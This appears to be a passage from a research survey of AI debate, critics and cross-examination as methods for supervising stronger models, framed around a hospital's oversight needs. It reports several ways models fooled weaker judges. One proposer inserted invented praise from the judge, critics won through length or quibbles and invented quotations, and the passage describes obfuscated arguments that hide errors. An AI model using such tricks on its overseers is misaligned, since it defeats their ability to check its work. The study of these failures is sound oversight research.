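Experiments from 2022 to 2024 mostly used reading comprehension, with debaters who could see the story and a judge who could see only quotations from it. Two early studies with only one or two turns found no significant gain from debate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used longer exchanges and found that debate beat consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found gains when strong models debated before weaker judges. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not significantly outperform asking a weak model judge the question directly, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Much of the earlier benefit probably came from passing evidence to a judge who lacked it, which would not help doctors who already have the whole record.

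Elasky and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge sees everything but is weaker than the proposer. In each of their five pairings, a stronger model was both proposer and critic, and a weaker model was the judge. Three pairings worked on 976 competitive programming problems, and two worked on 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Hidden tests and answer grids showed which verdicts were right. The baseline was open consultancy.

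They scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "wrong" verdicts. Each F1 score combines how often that verdict is right with the share of answers deserving it that receive it. A judge therefore can't score well by accepting everything. If 80% of answers are correct, doing so gives an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of only 44%. The table shows the change from consultancy to debate, with both kinds of mistake as a percentage of all answers.

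| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Macro-F1 (points) | Missed errors | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 |
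| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 |

Debate clearly helped three pairings and had no clear effect on the other two. Where it helped, it did so mostly because judges missed fewer errors than they did after consultancy. About 26% of the larger Qwen model's programs were wrong, and its judge missed roughly 61% of these after consultancy and 33% after debate. Label precision rose from about 75% to 84%.

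Compared with a judge who sees only the answer, a judge who sees a debate can produce more precise error labels even without catching more errors. In a set of 119 answers, 47 of them wrong, Opus 4.5 on its own rejected 28 wrong answers and 25 correct ones, so only 53% of its error labels were right. After debate, it caught three fewer errors but rejected only one correct answer, which raised its precision to 96% (25 of 26).

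For the larger Qwen pairing, debate's gain over consultancy halved to 7.3 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The original instructions had required so much scepticism that they lowered the consultancy score. When the judge was as large as the critic, the gain fell to 3.3 points, or 1.9 with the simpler instructions, which is within the noise. The debate score stayed between 0.83 and 0.85, so the gain shrank because the consultancy score rose.

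Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases, at a quarter to half of the cost. A second consultant was not an effective substitute for a critic, making no clear difference for one Qwen pairing and lowering macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the other.

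### When a criticism helps the judge

For a pairing to succeed, the critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was not better by any meaningful margin. The critic was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone isn't enough.

The judge also has to check the criticism instead of taking it on trust. Another model reviewed samples of correct verdicts and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking. In the successful pairings, judges did so in at least 91% of debates. The smaller gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and 16% when it saw a single critique. It seems to have relied on the second opinion instead of checking for itself.

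One example of a checkable criticism concerns a program for building trees. The task was to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or to report that none exists. The proposer's program reported that no tree exists only when s was less than n or too large. The unaided judge ran through the sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. The critic objected that the true minimum is 2n − 1, because in the flattest possible tree the root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains one. The judge confirmed this and tried n = 3 and s = 3. The program built a tree even though the smallest possible sum for three nodes is 5, so the judge rejected it.

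In a failed debate, the critic correctly pointed out that another program gave the wrong output for n = 0, but misstated that output as 0. The program printed 4, and the correct output was 1. The judge could have checked this by tracing three lines of code. Instead, it falsely claimed that the program contained a special case for n = 0 and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The two conditions are a plausible explanation, but five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either would be sufficient alone. The successful judges' macro-F1 was within three points of their critics', so an overseer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly and obtained similar labels. The judge's checking becomes valuable when the critic might be mistaken or dishonest.

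The hospital could test both conditions on past cases whose diagnoses later became certain. It would compare the critic's verdicts with those of unaided doctors and record whether the doctors looked up the results the critic cited.

### Flaws that the critic invents

A critic can reject a correct answer by describing a flaw that isn't there. Elasky and colleagues counted how often each critic agreed or disagreed with correct and wrong answers. The rates below are calculated from those counts, and the last column shows each critic's label precision.

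| Critic | Task | Wrong answers endorsed | Correct answers rejected | Rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 22% | 1% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 51% | 3% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 27% | 5% | 85% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 53% | 4% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 37% | 16% | 67% |

All five critics were more likely to endorse a wrong answer than to reject a correct one. The counts somewhat understate how often critics invented errors, because a critic that rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason is still scored as right.

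Invented flaws were more common in code, probably because a false account of what a program does looks convincing to a judge who isn't running it. In one case the critic traced a correct program by hand but forgot that a counter went down after each step, and concluded that the output was −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated its account. A false claim about a puzzle is harder to invent because it can be checked against several worked examples.

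Judges also invent flaws. Under the original instructions to look for counterexamples, the Qwen judge rejected a correct program that both the proposer and the critic had endorsed. The judge described a bug that the previous line of code prevented.

Label precision also falls here as the policy improves. If the share of wrong programs fell from 26% to 5% and the Qwen3.5-122B critic kept the same error rates, about 45% of its rejections would be right. The safest remedy is to require a criticism that someone can test mechanically. Running the program on the critic's input takes seconds and exposes an invented failure, if the correct output for that input is known. The critic also needs to be free to agree. In these experiments, it lost if it objected to an answer that the judge then accepted, which gave it a reason not to object by default.

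### Human judges who start with the wrong belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate corrects people's mistakes. Its five human experiments covered 507 judgements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read about the topic, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued assigned sides for three turns each, with at most 100 words per turn. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about the topic.

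Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but the debate group started ten points lower, which weakens the comparison. If people in the debate group had only become unsure and guessed, their accuracy would have risen to 50%, so only the last 7.6 points put the group above chance. Each choice marks one of two statements as wrong, so label precision equals accuracy, and about 42% of the negative labels after the debate would have fallen on true statements.

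Combining judgements improved accuracy. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it, compared with 62.5% for simple majority voting. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Confidence also helped in choosing which labels to keep. Among participants who were at least 85% confident after a debate, 75% were right, but only 28% of the judgements met that threshold.

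The results for model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had little to correct. Voting helped people but did not reliably help models. In panels of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one, while the opposite was true in panels of different models.

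### Judges swayed by style

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, studied whether a debater can win through style. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of them, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias by using jargon, arguing at greater length, relying on logical fallacies, or ordering its points so that an early impression would stick. Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit.

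The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap is larger than the effect of style, but it may not be due to speaking order. The truthful side always spoke first in two of the mysteries and always second in the other two, so the second pair could have been harder.

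Every participant in Liu and colleagues' study read a debate, so the study does not show that debate is worse than having no opponent. They also kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and none away from it, so the 8.6-point estimate applies to these selected manipulations, not to rhetoric in general.

The two human studies can both be right. Carro and colleagues compared judgements before and after a debate, while Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without manipulation. If the effect of style carried over, a liar with better rhetoric would remove about half of the 16-point gain from debate. The short turns in the first study may have limited such tactics, and nobody had trained its debaters to win.

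The detective debates also left out the rebuttals on which the 2018 argument depends. When the researchers rewrote one side, they kept the other side's words unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the fallacy or explain the jargon. The participants hadn't read the stories, so they couldn't check a disputed clue. Those whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This is only a correlation, but it fits the finding from code and puzzles that criticism helps when the judge can verify it.

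A single experiment could test the two results together. Participants would answer a question before and after a debate in which the truthful side, the false side, both or neither used manipulative rhetoric, with the speaking order randomised within each question. Only some opponents would be allowed to respond to the manipulation. If replies removed most of the manipulation's effect on participants' answers, an overseer could rely on opponents to counter it. Otherwise, the overseer would have to restrict what debaters may write, or base negative labels only on criticisms that someone has checked.

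## What happens when models are trained on debate verdicts

Irving and colleagues designed debate in 2018 as a training method, but the experiments with code, puzzles and human judges measured verdicts on answers that did not change in response to the judge. Elasky and colleagues did not study the value of debate for training. Training on a debate judge's verdicts could lead to the same judge hacking as training on a single judge's.

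A judge's missed-error rate is an average over the wrong answers it is given. Suppose that 98% of a policy's wrong answers contain only ordinary mistakes, and the judge misses 10% of these. The other 2% also contain a trick, such as a sentence claiming that an expert has checked the solution, and the judge misses 90% of these. The judge's overall missed-error rate is about 12%. If each round of training reproduces the two kinds of wrong answer in proportion to how many of each the judge misses, the rate rises to 22% after one round, 60% after two and 85% after three, even though the judge has not changed.

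A critic can point out the proposer's trick and so remove the reward for it. But training also changes the critic, and a critic rewarded for rejections will learn whatever makes the judge reject an answer. The judge misses more errors if the proposer learns to fool it, and rejects more correct answers if the critic does.

### A critic paid for the proposer's losses

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic slows this decay. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training a policy on a model's verdicts. They used competition mathematics problems similar to those in AIME. The same policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, played both proposer and critic. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they never updated. It could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy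 started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

One of their examples concerns two sums, E = x/y + y/z + z/x and F = y/x + z/y + x/z, where x, y and z are positive and E + F = 8. The task is to find the smallest possible value of E × F. Since this equals E(8 − E), it is smallest when E is as far from 4 as possible. The proposer assumed that E could fall to 3.62, which gave an answer of about 15.86. The critic correctly objected that no positive x, y and z produce that value of E. E cannot go below about 3.81, so the true minimum is about 15.97.

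The judge reads the question, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives 1 − r. If two of the eight votes accept the solution, the proposer receives 0.25 and the critic 0.75. The policy then writes several alternative responses at one randomly chosen turn, keeping any earlier turn fixed, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely, without using the answer key. About half of this training goes to solutions and half to critiques.

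### Tracking the judge

Kenton and colleagues used the answer key only to audit the judge. They measured how closely its verdicts followed the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (CA × WR − ME × FR) / √((CA + ME)(CA + FR)(WR + ME)(WR + FR)).

Here CA is the number of correct answers accepted, WR the number of wrong answers rejected, ME the number of missed errors and FR the number of false rejections. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

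Suppose a policy gives 100 answers, 70 of them correct, and the judge accepts 63 of the correct ones and 9 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.61. If training then leads the judge to accept 69 correct answers and 27 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.20. In both cases, 75% of the rejected answers are wrong (21 of 28, then 3 of 4), so label precision does not reveal the change. The MCC always has the same sign as J, the gap between the pass rates of correct and wrong answers.

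Without a critic, the judge's MCC declined steadily, and the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Before rounding, the critic added 2.11 points and the answer key added 4.67, so debate closed 2.11/4.67, or 45%, of the gap. This percentage is imprecise because the answer-key figure comes from a single run, and its 95% interval extends down to 75.9%. If the true figure were 75.9%, the same gain would close about two thirds of the gap.

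The stability matters more than the higher peak, because Kenton and colleagues needed the answer key to find each peak. An overseer without a key sees only the reward, which does not show when accuracy starts to fall, and so would probably train past the 72.6% peak. If a policy stays near its best accuracy, the overseer does not have to guess when to stop training.

Some of this stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. But when they matched earlier and later versions of the players against each other, the critic seemed to stop improving after about a quarter of training and the proposer after about 40%. This suggests that the contest had stabilized, not just that hacking had yet to begin.

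### What the players learned

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add made-up approval to its solutions. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss adds new ones, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that letter 8 of 9 has already been typed. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and always comes first, so it answered 128 instead of the correct 704. Its solution included invented remarks in which the judge praised the logic and a critic found no flaws, and the real judge accepted it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained invented remarks of this kind. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

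With a critic, the proposer stopped impersonating the judge, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex numbers. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Under a reward of 1 − r, a critic never gains by agreeing. Its objections therefore stop being useful as labels on their own, and the judge has to decide which ones matter.

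Training on rewards also overrode instructions to deceive. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give convincing wrong answers, training brought its accuracy back to a similar peak, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win. They call this a mild test because a model that had learned to deceive during training might be harder to correct.

### Keeping the critic from winning by length

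In the first experiments, the critic had no word limit. Its critiques grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long arguments. If the judge rejects every solution, correct and wrong answers earn the same reward, so the proposer cannot learn from it.

Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits gave similar accuracy, although at 150 words the critic began to use bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated. However, a critic may not be able to explain a subtle error in 100 words. Kenton and colleagues also say that, with current models and protocols, debate training probably leads to judge hacking by default unless something restrains the players.

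Other remedies did worse. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than having it judge each solution separately. Requiring numbered steps lowered the peak and sped up the decline. In preliminary runs, debates with an untrained critic or with draws allowed did no better than a judge alone.

Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped when the judge was weak, but not with the standard judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve the problems itself. Critics then bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution and using capital letters. When the proposer could reply, the weak judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and its accuracy nearly matched that of the standard judge with a critic alone.

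Critics also struggled to convince the judge of the truth. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained the critic with the answer key. When they rewarded the critic for giving correct verdicts itself, it learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or rarely changed. The critic can therefore recognise errors that it can't convince the judge of.

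### Spurious criticism and best-of-N selection

Two other studies found less favourable results for the trained critic. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also trained both players in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by sampling many responses and selecting the ones the judge scored highest. The table shows the main setup in each study.

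| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Competition mathematics | Harder problems from MATH | Code, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, formal proofs |
| Proposer and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B |
| Method | Training | Training | Selection |
| Length of critique | At most 50–150 words | At most 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |

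Wells and colleagues found that debate raised the proposer's accuracy more than training on the judge's verdict without a critic, but less than training on the answer key. As training continued, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, usually for not being a complete proof. When it had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge resisted for longer but showed the same trend. The results come from one random seed, and the researchers had refined the debate prompts more than the baseline prompts.

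Training on such a judge's verdicts can still improve accuracy because correct answers may receive more reward on average than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, only 24% of the answers it rejects are wrong, but J is still 0.2. An overseer could train on these verdicts, but they are too unreliable for deciding which individual answers are wrong.

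Wells and colleagues blame the fact that the critic is never rewarded for honesty and speaks last. Neither feature can fully explain why their result differs from Kenton and colleagues' main result, because Kenton and colleagues' critic had the same kind of reward and also spoke last. The word limit that Kenton and colleagues imposed is a likelier cause, since their critic also hacked the judge before they added it. The difficulty of the task may matter too. According to Kenton and colleagues, the Qwen policy could already solve most of its problems. If nearly all solutions are correct, a critic can rarely win except by attacking a correct one.

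Gould and colleagues generated 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 replies to each critique. For each exchange, the judge estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The researchers could then vary the selection pressure on the solver and critic separately by choosing the best of n solutions and the most damaging of m critiques. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered their accuracy even as the score rose. Adding a critic generally raised accuracy, but selecting the most damaging of ten critiques made almost no further difference. Replies helped on code and puzzles but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

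One program in the study computed the expected number of steps in a random walk from a formula. A weak critique tested a small case and wrongly concluded that the formula's answer, 6, was correct. A more damaging critique gave 4 as the correct value, and the judge's probability that the program was right fell from 0.59 to zero. The correct value is 5, so the judge reached the right verdict from a false calculation.

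The finding that an untrained critic is enough conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs. Selection is a weaker test than training because it can only pick responses the model already produces and can't discover a trick that works across many questions. The study also covered only 28 questions in its main analysis, and its debaters could not reason privately. Gould and colleagues suggest that a trained critic may become useful only after the proposer has learned to beat a fixed one.

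*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* (2026) reports that, with a frozen judge, consultancy became less accurate as the agent grew more capable, while debate's accuracy stayed level. But debate was only slightly more accurate than combining the judge's own verdicts on randomly masked images, so the opponent seems to have limited hacking without helping the judge do much better than it could alone.

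### Systematic errors and juries

Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer an argument towards the judge's blind spots. In the prime-counting game, for example, a proposer might claim that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Each time the critic makes the proposer split the range, the proposer chooses which half to say contains the extra prime, and it can keep choosing the half that contains 91. Many people think 91 is prime, although it is 7 × 13. A judge who made only that mistake would be right about 98 of the 99 numbers and still accept the false total.

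*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, an earlier theoretical post, formalizes the problem by assuming that the judge errs on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution, but that nobody knows which ones. Its protocol lets the debater attacking a claim manipulate some of the judge's answers, so the other debater needs an argument that holds up despite such errors.

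Voudouris proposes a jury as a partial remedy. If three jurors each err 20% of the time independently, a majority errs about 10% of the time. But if a debater finds a statement that 80% of people get wrong, a majority of three will be wrong about 90% of the time, more often than a single juror. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata develop the case for diverse juries in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026).

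Adding jurors to a model jury may reduce noise very little, because the jurors' errors can be highly correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of jurors that were copies of one Qwen3 model. With a correlation of ρ, averaging n votes reduces noise as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, so seven jurors at ρ = 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.04 independent jurors. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent. Carro and colleagues found no reliable benefit from expanding model panels from three judges to seven. Their debaters argued assigned statements and did not search for the jury's blind spots, so a jury could do worse against trained debaters.

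### Tasks without an answer key

Both training studies used math problems with known answers, and the selection study also used tasks whose answers a program could check. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a summary also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give maintainable code as an example of something developers want but tests cannot fully measure. Whether debate training improves such work is unknown. A persuasive argument may be harder to tell from a sound one when no calculation can settle the dispute. Neither training study trained debaters against human judges.

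The hospital could at least watch for decay by including past cases with known diagnoses in the training questions and tracking the judge's MCC on them. Kenton and colleagues' results give some reason to expect a decline to show up in these cases. Rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from the answer key did, perhaps because the same tricks work on many questions while mathematical skill is more specific. But if the judge makes different mistakes on unsolved cases, its MCC on the past cases could stay high while the policy learns to exploit it on the unsolved ones.

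## Cross-examination and errors nobody can locate

The hospital's doctors would notice if a model diagnosed Wilson's disease, in which copper builds up in the body, and later said that the patient's body handles copper normally. Cross-examination is a search for such contradictions. An examiner, usually another language model, lists the claims that an answer implies, then asks the author about them without explaining why, so that the author can't tailor its replies. If the replies conflict with the answer, the examiner labels the answer wrong.

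### Questioning a model about its own claims

An early test came from Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*. In one example, a model claimed that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is, the model answered Hymenaeus. In reply to two further questions, it said that Hera is the wife of Zeus and that she is the goddess of marriage. The examiner rejected the original claim, which the first answer contradicts. The other two answers suggest how the mistake arose.

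The examiner could ask follow-up questions for up to five turns, and the same model could play both roles. The table shows the results on four collections of factual questions when GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, examined its own claims three times and rejected those that failed at least twice. "Precision" in this study means label precision, and the last column can be calculated from the other three.

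| Questions | Claims that were wrong | Wrong claims caught | Label precision | Correct claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 20% | 78% | 81% | 5% |
| TriviaQA | 26% | 72% | 83% | 5% |
| Natural Questions | 50% | 77% | 79% | 20% |
| PopQA | 56% | 71% | 82% | 20% |

Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure gave a label precision of 75% to 80% but caught only 18% to 23% of the wrong claims. Cross-examination found three to four times as many errors at similar precision.

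The method rejected correct claims four times as often on the two collections where GPT-3 knew less. Precision held up there only because there were more errors to find. A likely reason for the false rejections is that a model that knows little about a subject also gets the follow-up questions wrong, and a false reply can contradict a true claim. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations by hand and found false replies in about 45% of those where the examiner had rejected a correct claim.

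False replies were even more common, at about 80%, when the examiner had accepted a wrong claim. In one case, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When the examiner asked how many it has, the model again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each. That describes a cube. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each. Repeating the question could not expose a mistake the model made consistently. Asking how many faces the solid has might have exposed it, because no ordinary solid has eight vertices, twelve edges and eight faces.

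The examiner reached no clear verdict in 9% to 15% of examinations, and Cohen and colleagues counted these as rejections, so some of the labels did not come from a contradiction. They attribute much of the method's success to the follow-up questions, but repetition may have contributed more. On Natural Questions, a single examination had an F1 score of 68.5 with follow-ups and 68.3 without them, while three examinations with a vote scored 78.0.

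The instructions also identified the questions as being about the models' own claim. Zhou found that seeing a finished answer biased a judge's own solution, so hiding the claim might expose more contradictions.

### Writing the questions from an explanation

When an examiner is told only to ask questions, the quality of the questions depends on the examiner. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) adds structure by breaking a question and a model's explanation into triples of subject, relation and object, then looking for triples that mention one of the possible answers or share a term. A language model turns these triples into yes-or-no questions, each with the reply that would be consistent with the explanation.

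One question describes a charity dinner at which a Jewish guest donated items for auction and a Sikh guest handed out flyers, and asks who was giving. A model explained that the Jewish guest was giving items but answered that the Sikh guest was giving. From the triples "Jewish person, was, donating items" and "donating items, is, giving items", the system asked whether donating the items implied giving them, and expected a yes. It also asked "Is donating items giving?" and expected a no. The expected no fits the model's final answer but contradicts its explanation, so a model that answered consistently with its explanation would fail the second check.

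Villa and colleagues had people rate the questions. The best version of their system produced 40 questions from 20 starting questions. Of these, 45% earned the top rating, which required that the question could reveal a contradiction and that its expected reply was correct. Another 30% were failures that a program could discard. The best language model working alone produced 60 questions, of which 38% earned the top rating and 7% were failures. With failures discarded, 64% of the system's questions and 41% of the model's had the top rating, but the samples are small. Villa and colleagues did not measure how often a contradiction exposed a false answer, so the study gives no estimate of label precision.

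*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) looks for signs of error subtler than an open contradiction. It feeds a model's first answer back into the conversation, asks further questions and tracks an uncertainty score. In its example, the score jumps when the first answer was false and stays fairly steady when it was true. The detector that produces the score still has to be trained on labelled answers from at least one subject.

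### Contradictions without a false claim

Two replies can seem to conflict even when both are true. Patients with Wilson's disease often have low copper in the blood and high copper in the urine. A model asked about "the copper level" might therefore answer "low" once and "high" another time. The Hera example also depends on wording, since a reader who takes "god" to include goddesses would accept the original claim.

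An examiner can also mistake a claim that a model is reporting for one it is making. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) concerns a system of several models working together. If one of them writes "the first agent wrongly gave the dose as 50 mg", the sentence contains a false dose but is true. A judge that looks only for conflicting doses would flag it.

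The wording of a question can change the reply. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) includes prompts that tell a model its answer is incorrect, suggest a false answer and ask again. A model that switches to the false answer has contradicted itself, but its first answer may have been right. An examiner who wants to detect false claims should therefore ask neutral questions.

To separate these cases, the hospital could first ask the model to define the disputed terms, then repeat both questions in new conversations with several neutral wordings. If the conflict disappears once the terms are fixed, it came from a misreading. If the replies vary with the wording alone, the model's knowledge is unstable, which is a reason for doubt but not for a negative label. If the conflict persists, the doctors still have to find out which statement is false. It also helps to give the examiner a "neutral" verdict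 for replies that neither support nor contradict the claim, as *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) does.

### Stopping a debater from changing definitions

Cross-examination has a different use in debate, where a dishonest debater may exploit an ambiguous word. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in 2019 in which people debated physics puzzles. The researchers wanted judges who did not know the answer to choose correctly more than 90% of the time, but dishonest debaters kept evading refutation by changing what their words meant.

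They use prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose a debater claims there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater says three are at most 5 and two are between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, both counts are right but the total counts 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong, because only 7 remains. The debater can wait for the objection and then choose the meaning that defeats it.

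The remedy is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, so that the opponent can later ask the copy what "between" means. The copy does not know which part of the argument is under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. In the example, it replies "greater than 5 and at most 10", which makes the count of two false. If it answers differently each time, the opponent can show the judge the inconsistency. Since nobody can copy a person, Barnes and colleagues suggested that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

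In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false part once the definitions are fixed.

Real debaters sometimes can't find the error in an argument they believe is wrong. Barnes once played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, the distances had to be equal, or someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake.

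### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, defines an obfuscated argument as one in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which of the many steps is wrong. By December 2020, the researchers had concluded that such cases were common.

Factoring gives a simple example. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number formed by multiplying two secret primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but no publicly known method can find its factors efficiently on an ordinary computer. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the candidates for its smallest factor into two ranges, and says that neither range contains a factor. Exactly one of the two claims about the ranges is false. If an honest opponent could always tell which one, they could factor the number. The debater then splits whichever range the opponent picks, and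 repeats this each round. An opponent who has to guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of still holding the range with the smallest factor after 20 splits.

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for defending any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Only the first assertion is wrong if A is false, and only the second is wrong if A is true, so nobody can tell which one is wrong without knowing whether A is true. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way, using a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and only one of them is false.

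This blocks negative labels because an honest critic can say only that there is an error somewhere, and a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. If each argument has 1,024 steps and the overseer checks 20 at random, it has about a 2% chance of finding the error in the false argument, and it finds none in the sound one. If the overseer accepted the complaint anyway, a critic could defeat any long argument, including sound ones. Requiring the critic to locate the error would cause missed errors instead, because a debater could defend any false claim by obfuscating it.

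Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could see through the factoring example, because factoring is known to be hard. They saw no such warning sign in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long. Less than half of one such argument contained around 30 claims, and judges often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to favour the honest side.

Asking the debater to write out every step doesn't always work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a computation that is short for an AI can become too long to write down once it is broken into steps a person can check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer could trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

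### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a debate in which the critic does not have to locate the error. The critic, Bob, only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim at issue is true.
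2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few parts.
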